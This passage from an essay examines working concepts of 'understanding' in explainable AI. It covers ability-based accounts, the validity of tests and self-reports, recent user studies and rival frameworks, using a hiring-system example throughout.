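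The repair weakens one of Speith and colleagues' reasons for choosing abilities, which was that researchers can observe them. Nobody can observe the developer's reasoning as long as he has no way to communicate. The more purely cognitive the abilities are, the better they fit our judgments about who understands, but the more they resemble the inner states that Speith and colleagues hoped to avoid. In most studies this will matter little, since participants who can speak and type will usually show what they can work out. It could matter a lot for people with disabilities, and a company that uses a test to decide who may oversee its system should take particular care over them.

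### Abilities without understanding

The opposite worry is that people could have the abilities without understanding the system. Speith and colleagues consider someone who parrots an explanation, someone who predicts a system's outputs by luck, and someone who leaves all the thinking to a reliable explanation tool. They doubt that these people have the abilities at all. They write that "mere parroting arguably does not count as explaining" and that lucky guessing is fundamentally different from predicting.

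The answer is sound for guessing, because they described predicting from the start as something a person does reliably. If the system has only two outputs, "invite" and "reject", a manager who tosses a coin will be right about three applicants in a row one time in eight. But she won't keep being right over many applicants, and a careful test can include enough of them to rule out luck. Her unreliability is enough to explain why she lacks the ability, without any account of what goes on in her head.

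Parroting is different. Suppose the software company gives the manager a card that reads, "The system ranked this applicant tenth mainly because she has only two years of relevant experience." The statement is true, and the manager reads it out to April. Speith and colleagues say that explaining can mean providing causal information about an event. By that description, the manager has explained the ranking, since she has told April its main cause.

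To say that she hasn't really explained it, we have to add a condition to the description, and the natural one is that a person explains something only if she grasps what she is saying. But grasping was the puzzling notion that abilities were supposed to spell out. If understanding a system means being able to explain it, and explaining it means describing it with understanding, the account is circular. A philosopher who thinks understanding is an inner state could fairly point out that the added condition brings that state back into the account.

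One way out of the circle is to say that the manager simply lacks further abilities, as Delarivière and Van Kerkhove say of people who have learned answers by rote. She can't rephrase the explanation or say whether April would have ranked higher with four years of experience. Speith and colleagues suggest the same two checks for detecting parrots. If the checks define the difference and don't merely detect it, then an explainer is just someone with a wider range of abilities, and nobody has to mention grasping.

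It isn't clear which of these Speith and colleagues have in mind. They present the checks as advice on how to measure understanding carefully, which suggests the checks detect something further. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove can say there is nothing further to detect, but they are defending a claim about the nature of understanding. Speith and colleagues declined to make such a claim, so it would be strange if their reply depended on one.

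Speith and colleagues could more modestly claim that accountability requires the wider range of abilities, and leave open whether those abilities constitute understanding or only accompany it. A manager who can only read from a card will let April down as soon as April asks a follow-up question. For the purpose of accountability, the manager's lack of understanding matters because it makes her fail at this part of her job. This argument avoids the circle without any metaphysics. It also makes the six clusters less separate than they look, because a person who can answer April's question about four years of experience is already predicting as well as explaining.

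A person who relies on a tool is a further test of this answer. Suppose the manager has, instead of the card, a program that can rephrase its explanations and answer hypothetical questions. When April asks her follow-up question, the manager types it in, and April gets a correct reply. The manager now passes both checks, at least while she has the program open, although she may understand no more than she did with the card. The remarks about parroting do not settle whether she has the ability to explain.

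Speith and colleagues can still ask what the ability is for. If April only needs correct information about her rejection, the manager and the program together provide it. If the company relies on the manager to notice when the program is wrong, she needs some ability that doesn't depend on the program. In both cases, the purpose determines whether the manager may use the program in a test, so we don't first have to decide who or what understands. The approach succeeds here, but only if somebody has stated the purpose in enough detail, including what should happen when the program fails.

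Purposes can also conflict. Speith and colleagues mention settings in which the people who build, explain and use a system have opposing interests. The company might prefer an explanation that makes April feel she understands her rejection and has no grounds to complain. They conclude that such cases call for especially robust tests of ability rather than people's own reports of how well they understand.

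They admit that even someone who reliably has the abilities might not satisfy a demanding account of understanding. This is less damaging than it may seem, because if a manager lacks some further inner state but would do and say the right thing in every possible situation, it is hard to see how April could be worse off. But nobody tests for every situation. When the company changes its hiring criteria, a seemingly harmless difference in inner states may turn out to be a difference in what two managers can do. The admission is therefore safe only for differences that would never matter in practice, not for ones that merely haven't mattered yet.

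### What explanations can deliver

Even if abilities are the right aim, XAI methods may not be able to produce them. In *What do algorithms explain?* (*Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, 2024), Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues argue that researchers have promised far too much. They find the same pattern of reasoning across the literature. A machine learning model is said to lack a capability such as interpretability, an XAI algorithm is supposed to add that capability through an explanation, and the explanation is supposed to achieve a goal such as trust.

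Renftle and colleagues object that most of these capabilities lack a precise definition and that their connection with the goals is far from obvious. For example, people affected by a decision may hear an explanation and still not accept it as a justification. They may also trust a model without any explanation, because it has done well in the past or because they trust the people who recommend it. Renftle and colleagues conclude that most of the proposed capabilities are too demanding.

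To find out what XAI algorithms can do, they imagine a user called Alice whose spam filter has caught one of her emails. She might ask why the filter classified this email as spam, how the filter works, why it disagrees with her, or what distinguishes spam from normal email in general. They list seven such questions and argue that current XAI algorithms answer only the question of how the filter distinguishes spam from everything else. Stated generally, this is the question of how to represent a machine learning model "as a simple function that uses interpreted attributes", meaning features that people have words for.

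Answering the question involves two difficulties, approximation and translation. The hiring system may combine thousands of numbers in a way nobody could follow, so an XAI algorithm replaces it with something simpler that gives nearly the same rankings. The simpler the replacement, the less faithful it usually is. Translation is needed because the system may rely on quantities that do not correspond to the concepts a manager would recognise, such as experience or education. Renftle and colleagues say that translation can be easy, hard or impossible, depending on the application.

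Their most surprising claim is that XAI algorithms do not show Alice why the filter classified her email as spam. In their view, a proper answer must cover how the developers chose and trained the model, which XAI algorithms usually leave out. This is a strict reading of "why", since most people would accept "because it contains the word 'money'" as at least part of an answer, and April would probably accept a list of the things that counted against her. But even on a more generous reading, an approximate answer can be less informative than it looks.

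To explain the problem, Babic and colleagues give the example of Steve, whom a bank has refused a loan. A popular method called LIME builds a simple linear model that gives the same result as the complicated one in Steve's case, and then shows, say, how much his income and debts mattered. For another applicant, Stacey, LIME would build a different linear model with different weights, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere. So if the manager learned from such an explanation how April's experience affected her rank, the manager could easily be wrong about the next applicant.

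All this bears on premise 3. Renftle and colleagues object to capabilities that researchers attribute to models and algorithms, such as being explainable, whereas Speith and colleagues describe abilities that people have. The claim that April needs to be able to assess her rejection can be true even though no algorithm can currently help her do it. If anything, describing the ability she needs makes the shortfall easier to see. A claim that a method "improves interpretability" is hard to refute, but researchers can test whether applicants who receive its explanations are any better at recognising unreasonable rejections.

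But in premise 1, the role of a concept of understanding is to connect explanations with desiderata, so it must address both. Speith and colleagues begin with the desiderata and work back to what people must be able to do, while Renftle and colleagues begin with the algorithms and arrive only at a simplified and translated description of a model. Such a description might well help a manager roughly predict rankings, but it is much less clear that it would enable April to assess her rejection, because she would need some idea of what a reasonable ranking would have been. If it would not, she needs something else, such as the company's reasons for its hiring criteria or a lawyer who knows what to ask for, and a metaphysical definition of understanding would not supply either.

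## Whether tests of ability measure understanding

Researchers can test whether an explanation makes people better at predicting a system's outputs. If they then report that the explanation improved understanding, they assume that the test measures understanding. The strongest methodological objection to a working concept is that nobody can justify this assumption, because nobody has said what understanding is. A high score could reflect a good memory, patience or skill at reading charts.

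In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid, and the objection is stronger on one view than on the other.

### What makes a test valid

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, defend a realist view that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Bathroom scales are valid for weight because people have weight and heavier people press harder on the plate. No instrument could have measured phlogiston, however consistent its readings, because phlogiston doesn't exist. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, adds an intermediate case, in which we are fairly confident that a trait exists but can't be sure that changes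 in it affect the instrument's readings.

Neither of the two conditions depends on what anyone knows, so a test can meet both before there is any theory of the attribute it measures, as thermometers did with temperature. The lack of a metaphysically complete account of understanding therefore doesn't make a test of it invalid, although it makes it harder to find out whether the test is valid.

The realist view is harder to apply to a concept that researchers chose because it was useful. Speith and colleagues grouped six kinds of ability together because XAI needs all of them, but the six may have no single attribute behind them, just as skill at household repairs has none. If there is no such attribute, no test is valid for understanding as such, though one test could still be valid for the ability to predict and another for the ability to explain. A realist would then ask researchers to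 write "improved people's ability to predict the system" instead of "improved understanding", which seems a small change.

She might also doubt that an ability can cause anything. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, which explains nothing. Similarly, if "the ability to predict" only means getting predictions right, it can't be what causes a good score on a prediction test. The best reply is probably that the hiring manager has learned something that causes both her score and her success with the next applicant, and that the test measures this, whatever it turns out to be.

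The older and more widely held view goes back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. They were concerned with attributes such as anxiety, which have no agreed standard to check a test against. They held that such a concept gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it with other concepts and with observable behaviour. Researchers derive predictions from the network and check them. A successful prediction supports both the test and the theory, while a failed one means that something has to change, though not necessarily the test. Borsboom and colleagues object that this approach is about knowledge, meaning and correlation, when it should be about what exists and what causes what.

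A working concept fits the second view better, because the network can start small. The model that Langer and colleagues proposed already supplies a few links. Better explanations should raise scores on tests of understanding, people who do well on one test should tend to do well on others, and high scorers should be better at meeting desiderata such as detecting unfairness. But these links have to hold, and if they don't, a researcher can't excuse the failure by saying that she only had a working concept.

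The realists are still right that two tests can agree closely without either of them measuring understanding, because people who concentrate do better at almost everything. To rule this out, researchers have to change something, such as the quality of an explanation, and see whether the scores change too.

### Asking people whether they understand

The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understand. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán et al., 2025) examined 82 studies in which doctors, patients or other users tried out explanations from a real AI model. Of these, 33 evaluated understanding, and 17 of those 33 relied only on participants' self-reports. Just two used a questionnaire to find out how participants pictured the system.

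The reviewers also noticed that researchers ask two different questions. One is whether users can interpret the explanation, for example whether a scatterplot of patients is easy to read. The other is whether they can interpret the model's behaviour, for example when and why it might give a wrong recommendation. A clinician who ticks "I understood" might mean either. In one of the reviewed studies, most of the medical experts found the charts easy to interpret and could pick out the most influential factors, but the charts did not explain the model's behaviour to them.

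Psychologists have long known that people overrate their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices work. After trying, people gave themselves lower ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

An experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets us check such ratings against a known answer. The researchers asked 200 people online to predict whether an AI would label a wavy curve "A" or "B". There was no AI. The researchers had added a small peak to half of the curves and a small valley to the other half, among random bumps of about the same size. They labelled each curve according to which it had and presented the labels as the AI's decisions. A heatmap coloured the part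 of the curve that supposedly mattered. For one group, it covered the right stretch. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it did. Everyone had twenty practice curves with feedback and then twenty test curves without.

With the correct heatmap, people got 69% of the test curves right on average. The groups with less correct heatmaps got 62.5%, 54% and 52.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two groups was too uncertain to interpret. Scores clearly fell when heatmap correctness dropped to 70%, and a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference.

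Baer and colleagues provide the causal evidence a realist asks for. They changed only the position of the heatmap, so patience or a good memory can't explain why one group did better than another, though they may explain differences within a group.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell much less. When asked afterwards, 59% of the people with the correct heatmap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% and 37% in the two worst groups, or about 38 people across those two groups. Nobody in either group got more than 15 of the 20 test curves right, and only six of the 98 people in them could say that peaks and valleys were what mattered. It is hard to think of any account of understanding, whether as an inner state or an ability, on which most of those 38 people understood the AI, so we can reject their self-reports without first settling what understanding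 is.

Among people with the correct heatmap, those who rated the explanations higher also tended to predict better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement). In the other groups, this link mostly disappeared. But a hiring manager usually can't tell whether the explanation on her screen is correct, so she can't tell whether her confidence is a sign that she can predict well.

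### Predicting without being able to explain

Prediction tests are about as old as the best-known XAI methods. In 2016, LIME's developers had people choose the better of two models after reading LIME's explanations. Two years later, the same group compared LIME with a successor, Anchors, by asking students to predict what a model would do with new cases. Such tests avoid the problem with self-report, but their results can conflict with those of other tests of ability.

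Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern that the AI used. Of the 51 people with the correct heatmap, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves. Twelve of the 23 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two named none. At 85% correctness, 17 people named the right pattern, but only eight of them correctly predicted at least 16 curves.

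Leue and colleagues require only one or several abilities for understanding, so by their standard the nine good predictors who named the wrong pattern understood the AI. Someone who thinks understanding means grasping the rule would probably say they didn't. Neither verdict follows from Speith and colleagues' concept, because it allows for a person having one ability and lacking another.

For many purposes, a working concept of understanding is enough to choose between the tests, as long as somebody has said what the ability is for. We can trust the prediction test for the careers consultant, but a manager who has to answer April's challenge shouldn't get credit for a high prediction score if she gives the wrong reason.

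It can't explain why the measures disagree, and sometimes that matters more. Perhaps the nine people knew the right pattern but described it badly, because the shape of a curve is hard to put into words. They would then go on predicting well if the curves changed. Or perhaps they had a false idea of the rule and had learned a trick that worked on these curves, in which case they might not predict well on others. Baer and colleagues can't tell which it was, and they suggest interviewing people or asking them to think aloud. That would be a psychological investigation of what people have in mind, which is much easier than giving a metaphysical account of understanding.

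In *CoAX*, for example, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted an AI's decisions, such as whether it would classify a wine as high or low quality from five attributes like alcohol and acidity. Sometimes the students saw no explanation, sometimes they saw bars showing how important each attribute was to the decision, and sometimes the bars also showed which label each attribute favoured.

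All the students who saw the last kind of explanation ended up roughly adding up the bars on each side and picking the label with the larger total. This works well, but it requires no knowledge of how the model treats alcohol. Students who saw the simpler importance bars used a wider range of methods. Some recalled earlier wines with similar values for the most important attributes. One compared the sizes of two bars and ignored how much alcohol or vinegar taint the wine had, which is a mistake because the importance of an attribute depends on its value.

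The researchers then tested 335 people online, after excluding another 165 who failed a comprehension check. Each participant had two sessions, each with ten practice cases followed by 36 test cases. People who had practised with explanations saw them for only half of the test cases. Without them, they still generally did better than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something about the model. But they often stopped using the adding-up method when the bars disappeared. It then best matched people's answers in only 32% to 65% of the sessions, depending on the dataset. In the rest, people seem to have relied instead on a few attributes that they thought mattered. Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred these methods by fitting a computer model to people's answers, so the figures are estimates.

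The same model can simulate participants taking the test. They have memories that fade, and they recall similar cases or add up scores. Their marks were very close to those of real participants, though some agreement was expected because the researchers had tuned the model to people's answers. The result still suggests that nothing deeper than these few methods is needed to produce the marks, and a realist would conclude that the test measures how well people apply them.

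Predicting with the explanation on the screen and predicting without it are therefore different tests, though both belong to Speith and colleagues' predicting cluster. The first largely measures how well people read the explanation, and the second measures what they have retained about the system. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues draw a similar distinction between understanding an explanation and understanding a model. As with the manager's explanation program, the right test depends on whether she has to notice when the explanation is wrong.

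### Doing well without knowing how the system works

The link from understanding to desiderata is the most important one in the network, and it is where the evidence from 2026 is weakest.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, report preliminary results from 42 participants who estimated how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. They saw a model's estimate and charts of how temperature, wind speed and other factors contributed to it. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made silly errors, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Half of the participants could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the other half had a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants first practised on sixteen cases, with feedback on their own errors and the model's.

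On new cases, the participants' estimates were off by about 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. The chatbot made no detectable difference. Participants then answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the model worked and eight about where it made errors. They got 48% of the first set right and 33% of the second. Random guessing would give 20% and 17%.

Participants improved on the model's estimates with only a modest grasp of how it worked. Kruschel and colleagues can't tell from this design whether participants developed a real understanding or simply learned rules that happened to suit the task. They add that participants could also have corrected the model from common sense, such as knowing that fewer people cycle in a gale. There was no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much the charts contributed.

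Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, studied a case much closer to April's. They built a dashboard called FairAware, which shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to job seekers. It combines four measures of fairness into an overall score. One measure is the share of candidates whose result would change if, say, their gender were different. The data were artificial, with built-in biases by age, gender and language. The participants, 35 people who worked in human resources and 35 job seekers, had to choose an attribute such as gender and name the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most.

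Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly identified the disadvantaged group. All of them took a nine-question test on the fairness measures and the overall score before and after using the dashboard, and the median result afterwards was only 43%. The time participants spent on the task predicted who would find the disadvantaged group, but their test results and their ratings of their own understanding did not.

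The study may have found no link because the test was bad. Verheyden and colleagues wrote it themselves because, as they acknowledge, there was no validated test for this purpose. The study may also have been too small or too strict to detect a link. Of the 28 people who failed the task, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and some of them may have seen the bias.

Verheyden and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the task didn't require understanding. The dashboard displays each group's scores, so a user can point to the worst-scoring group without knowing what the scores mean. Judging from their design, this seems the most likely explanation to me.

 

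If that is right, the result counts against a simple version of the network, in which more understanding always helps, but not against the test. Verheyden and colleagues suspect that understanding would matter more in harder tasks, such as weighing one measure of fairness against another or justifying a choice to colleagues, but they did not test this. Sam's audit is a task of that kind, so his employer shouldn't be reassured by the 42 people who could find the worst group.

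People's ratings of their own understanding were again a poor guide, correlating only weakly with the test results (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar people already were with fairness measures (0.51). The test was also new, so the weak correlation alone doesn't show that the ratings were at fault. But together with Baer and colleagues' result, it gives a company good reason not to accept a manager's word that she understands. Verheyden and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the AI Act. They argue that a confident user who has read the interface once without grasping the measures doesn't provide the human oversight the Act requires.

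### How many questions rule out luck

A company that tests its managers also needs to know how often someone would pass by guessing. Suppose the hiring system has two outputs, "invite" and "reject", and a manager who knows nothing about it tosses a coin for each of ten applicants. Her answers can turn out right or wrong in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. In 45 of them she gets eight right, in ten she gets nine, and in one she gets all ten. Her chance of getting at least eight right is therefore 56/1,024, or about 5.5%.

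With twenty applicants and a pass mark of sixteen, the same calculation gives 6,196 out of 1,048,576, or about 0.6%. Baer and colleagues' test had this form. If all 51 people with the correct heatmap had been guessing, we would expect fewer than one of them to get at least sixteen right, but 23 did. So the nine people who named the wrong pattern were not just lucky.

The shorter test is easier to pass by luck than it looks. If a hundred managers take it without knowing anything, five or six will probably pass. A manager who may retake it with new applicants has roughly a one in four chance of passing by luck within five attempts.

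Test designers can also offer more answers to choose from. Kruschel and colleagues gave five options for each question about the model, so a guesser would get one in five right on average, but would still have about a 5.6% chance of getting at least four of the eight questions right. An average of 48% across 42 people is therefore good evidence that the group had learned something, but a score of four out of eight is weak evidence about any one person. The average is enough for a researcher comparing explanation methods, but not for a regulator who has to decide about a particular manager.

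Verheyden and colleagues reduced guessing by adding an "I don't know" option and making six of their nine questions open-ended. Open-ended questions also help prevent people from getting credit for recognising a right answer they couldn't have produced, though somebody has to mark the responses.

### Memorised rules and counterfactual questions

A longer test doesn't help screen out someone who relies on a rule that is usually right. Suppose the system rejects 80% of applicants, and a manager has noticed only that it rejects most people, so she answers "reject" every time. The table compares her chance of passing with that of a manager who tosses a coin, if the company picks the applicants for the test at random and sets the pass mark at 80%.

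| Applicants in the test | Needed to pass | Tosses a coin | Always answers "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 68% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 40 | 32 | 0.01% | 59% |

The coin-tosser's chances in the table assume two equally likely answers for each applicant. Doubling the length of the test all but eliminates the coin-tosser's chance of passing and barely changes the other manager's. The company could stop the other manager from passing by using equal numbers of invited and rejected applicants, as Baer and colleagues did with their two kinds of curve, but a manager with a slightly better rule would still pass.

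Suppose the system looks only at test scores and invites everyone with 70 points or more. In this company, applicants with at least five years' experience nearly always score above 70, and the others nearly always score below. A manager who believes that the system goes by experience will predict its decision correctly for nearly every applicant, however many she is tested on, even though the system doesn't use experience at all.

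A counterfactual question can show that her rule is wrong. The company shows her an applicant with six years' experience and 75 points, whom the system invited, and asks what it would have done if the applicant had only two years' experience. She says that the system would have rejected the applicant, but it would still have sent an invitation. In ordinary test cases, experience and test scores are correlated, as they are among real applicants. The counterfactual question changes the experience and keeps the score fixed, so her rule and the system's give different answers. The company can find the right answer by running the system again on the altered application.

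These are the what-if questions that many philosophers associate with understanding why something happened, and Speith and colleagues recommend similar questions for detecting people who parrot an explanation. But a manager can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the test needs several. The questions also reveal mistakes only about the attributes that somebody thought to change. If the company publishes the questions in advance, people will memorise the answers to those as well.

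No test of ability can prove understanding, either. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that someone can replicate a process without understanding it, and mentions the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book.

A manager with a rule book that covered every possible applicant would raise the same question about understanding as the vast look-up table for falling bodies, and more test questions wouldn't help to answer it. Real managers have short rules and limited memories, so in practice a few well-chosen questions should identify most of those who follow rules without understanding.

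So far the case for counterfactual questions rests more on this reasoning than on experiments. Baer and colleagues tested only ordinary predictions, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits counterfactual ones. Verheyden and colleagues come close by proposing short quizzes inside the dashboard, with questions such as whether the fairness score would go up, go down or stay the same if one group's result got worse.

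Researchers don't have to agree on what understanding is to find out whether counterfactual questions add anything. They could give managers both kinds of test and then change the pool of applicants so that experience and test scores are no longer correlated. If the counterfactual questions measure something that the ordinary ones miss, managers who passed both tests should keep predicting well, while those who passed only the ordinary test should start to make mistakes.

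## Rival working concepts and how to choose between them

If researchers judge a concept of understanding only by its usefulness, more than one may qualify. The abilities approach already has competitors, and applying them sometimes leads to different conclusions about who understands a system. One links understanding to success in using a system, and another distinguishes knowing facts about a system from being able to do something with it.

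### Success in using a system

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes that the field call its goal "understandable AI". He doubts that anyone will find necessary and sufficient conditions for an explanation in machine learning. He thinks the common feature of XAI methods is that they provide understanding, so he needs an account of understanding instead.

Páez starts from an example of Henk de Regt's that resembles the house fire. A student may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming but lack a model of the climate that connects the cause with its effect. He judges whether she has grasped the connection by whether she can use what she knows.

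The relevant uses are mostly inferences. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, call their account inferentialist. Páez quotes them as saying that someone who understands a thing can answer what-if questions about its past and future, and can work out how to change it to get a result she wants. For the hiring system, this might mean working out where April would rank if the company stopped counting experience. Páez adds that people also show understanding when they repair a system, profit from it or game it.

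He calls understanding a success concept because a person who keeps drawing wrong conclusions about a system doesn't understand it, however confident she feels. Following Ylikoski, he also holds that we use a person's performance to judge whether her inner picture of a thing is correct, not the other way round.

Much of this overlaps with the clusters of predicting and intervening, but Páez also requires something that connects the abilities. A person must be able to identify a system's parts, and how they depend on each other, well enough to use that knowledge. Someone who can only recognise that "10" is April's rank would get little or no credit for understanding. Páez gives no fixed list of uses, and he argues that standards of understanding vary with context, as they have in the history of physics. In the seventeenth century, physicists found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted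 on each other by contact, but after Newton's success they accepted gravity acting at a distance.

This account leads Páez to favour surrogate models, simpler models that roughly imitate a whole system. If the surrogate is a decision tree, a manager can answer a what-if question by following a different branch. He is much less keen on counterfactual statements about single outputs. Many methods produce these by changing one input and keeping the others fixed, as if the inputs had no effect on each other. But April can't gain two years' experience without also getting two years older. Páez concludes that she can learn from such a statement how to change the output, but not why it would change.

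Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) in support. People who saw only counterfactuals did no better than people who saw no explanation, either at identifying the factor behind a system's advice or at predicting its advice in new situations. People who saw rules did better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice. An earlier study that Páez also cites found that decision rules improved understanding and trust more than counterfactuals did. But if understanding is success in drawing inferences, it is a serious problem that rules didn't help people predict new cases, so the 2021 experiment supports his doubts about counterfactuals better than his preference for rules.

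### Four fields

Buschmeier and colleagues published a rival model in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2025. It separates comprehension (knowing that something is so) from enabledness (knowing how to do or decide something). Each can be shallow or deep, which gives four combinations. They want to describe how a person moves between these combinations during an explanation, so that the explainer, whether a teacher or an AI system, can adapt to that person.

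One of their examples is a short program that prints the song "99 bottles" by repeating a few lines of code as long as a counter is above zero. A beginner with shallow comprehension knows that the lines repeat under this condition. With deep comprehension, she also sees that the repeated lines lower the counter, and she may notice that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness would let her change the program to start at 77, and deep enabledness would let her rearrange it to correct the grammar.

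People can have more of one kind of understanding than the other. Native speakers of English choose correctly between "I eat" and "I am eating", but many couldn't explain the choice. Someone may know a lot about spinning wheels and fibres without being able to spin a usable thread. A person with enough of both has what Buschmeier and colleagues call agency, because she can use what she knows flexibly to reach her own goals.

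Buschmeier and colleagues expect large mismatches between comprehension and enabledness to be rare, because each helps the other grow. A beginner who tries out changes to a program learns what its lines mean, and can then make better changes. They even write that the extreme case of shallow comprehension with deep enabledness doesn't occur in real life. This is hard to reconcile with their example of native speakers, unless they mean only complex actions that people learn from explanations.

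Their model is more favorable to people who rely on tools than the abilities approach is. Enabledness includes using outside help, such as chatbots and colleagues, and it is deeper if a person knows several sources of help and can choose the right one in a new situation. So the manager who answers April's questions by typing them into an explanation program has some enabledness, but she can't have the deepest kind without comprehension, because she has to know what to ask. Speith and colleagues doubt that a person who leaves all the thinking to a tool has the relevant ability at all.

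Buschmeier and colleagues deliberately set aside several philosophical questions. They treat the difference between understanding and knowledge as marginal and say they are neglecting the debate about it. They also give no fixed definition of "deep", since depth depends on the subject and the person's goal.

### An ontology with two principles

Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano, at the same research centre, began building an ontology of understanding in *Towards a BFO-based Ontology of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions*. In computer science, an ontology classifies the things in some domain and the relations between them, precisely enough for software to use. The researchers write that they "do not seek to capture reality in its totality", and they appeal to two principles of ontology design.

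Perspectivalism is the principle that several theories may represent the same topic accurately, and that it may be impossible to reduce them to one. Booshehri and colleagues suggest dealing with this by dividing an ontology into modules, each maintained by experts in one discipline. Psychologists might maintain a module on how the hiring manager pictures the ranking system, and linguists one on what she says and does while someone explains it to her.

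According to fallibilism, scientists may have to revise any statement when new evidence appears, but they can meanwhile treat it as a candidate for the truth. So the psychologists and linguists could both be right about the manager, and either group might later find out it was wrong.

Neither principle makes usefulness the only standard. Booshehri and colleagues say they are trying to balance utility with realism, and they take a position on what understanding is, classifying it as a private mental process that unfolds over time. Other people can observe only what Booshehri and colleagues call understanding displays, such as a nod, a paraphrase or a relevant question.

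They propose tracking the process along several dimensions and, as a first attempt, borrow the six levels of Bloom's original taxonomy. They illustrate this with an invented formula that gives a learner six curves, one for each level. Over ten units of time, her knowledge curve rises from 1.5 to about 4.1, while her evaluation curve rises only from about 0.8 to 1.5.

If understanding is a process, it is unclear whether the hiring manager understands the system while she is asleep. On the abilities approach she obviously does, because she hasn't lost any abilities. The answer would make no difference to an employer, so researchers can disagree about what sort of thing understanding is and still use the same tests. But the example also shows that a concept can be incomplete and still take a metaphysical position. Booshehri and colleagues say what understanding is and expect that someone may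 correct them, whereas Speith and colleagues decline to say.

### April tries out her application

Suppose the company tells April that the system would have ranked her fourth with four years' experience instead of two. Later it gives her a web page where she can try other changes to her application. After an afternoon, she has discovered that small improvements in both experience and test score help her more than a large improvement in either, and she can usually predict what the page will show. Buschmeier and colleagues describe a bank customer who learns about a loan system in much the same way.

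| Concept | After the message | After the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | April can intervene on her application in one way | She can predict her own rank and intervene in several ways, but can't yet assess whether the rejection was reasonable |
| Success in use (Páez) | She knows how to change her rank but doesn't understand why it would change | Unclear: she draws correct what-if inferences, but knows little about how the factors depend on each other |
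| Four fields (Buschmeier and colleagues) | Shallow comprehension and shallow enabledness | Both are deeper, and she has some agency |

On all three concepts, April is better off after the afternoon than after the message. The concepts differ most over the message. Speith and colleagues say that counterfactual statements can support the ability to intervene, which they regard as a form of understanding. Páez denies that counterfactual statements provide understanding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed one of the best-known methods for generating such statements, wrote that explanations should help a person "act rather than merely understand". If the company advertises that its messages help applicants understand its decisions, the claim is true on one concept and false on another, even though everyone agrees about what April can now do.

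April's agency is also less certain than the table suggests. Buschmeier and colleagues say that the bank customer gains agency by exploring the loan system. But at the end of their paper, they say agency includes knowing an AI system's biases and its potential to exclude people. April might spend all day on the page without finding out that the system marks women down, because she sees only changes to her own application and may not think to change her gender.

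### What could decide between them

One way to choose is to see which concept has the most predictive value. The company could give rejected applicants three tests, one based on each concept, and find out which scores best predict who gets an interview next time. The test most like reapplying would probably predict this best, but a different test might better predict who notices an unjust rejection. So someone has to choose which outcome to predict before using predictive value to choose a concept.

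A concept may also come with predictions. Buschmeier and colleagues' claim that comprehension and enabledness grow together could turn out to be false. The abilities approach makes no comparable claim, since it allows a person to have one ability and lack another. Nine people in Baer and colleagues' experiment predicted well but named the wrong pattern. They seem to count against the four-field model only weakly, because they had only dealt with the kind of curve they had practised on, and deep enabledness in the model requires coping with unfamiliar situations. If they had kept predicting well after the curves changed, the evidence against the model would be stronger. This exposure to evidence counts in the model's favour by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, because only a concept that yields generalisations can be tested in this way.

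Fit with a purpose settles more cases. A regulator writing requirements for overseers needs a list of things they must be able to do, and the six clusters provide one. Someone designing a system that adapts its explanations would probably find the four fields more useful, since she has to decide whether a user needs more facts or more practice. A developer choosing between explanation methods could follow Páez and check whether people come away with a connected picture or only isolated facts. The three concepts compete mainly when everyone has to share one definition, as in a law or a technical standard.

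Agreement across disciplines doesn't help much in choosing between these concepts. Buschmeier and 19 co-authors combined work from several disciplines, so their model does about as well on this criterion as the abilities approach. Both groups drew on Bloom's taxonomy, so their support isn't entirely independent. Buschmeier and colleagues found no clear distinction between comprehension and enabledness in the taxonomy and had to add it themselves. Páez would come last because he relies mostly on philosophers of science, but that would be an odd reason to ignore his doubts about counterfactuals.

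If none of these criteria decides the matter, people may choose based on their view of what understanding is. Buschmeier and colleagues treat comprehension as more than an ability, but they admit that other people can observe it only through abilities. Booshehri and colleagues also treat a correct answer as a sign of a private process. Páez would judge understanding by the performance itself. A theory of understanding might settle who is right, but a researcher loses nothing by leaving the question open as long as she would reach the same verdict with each concept on everyone she could test.

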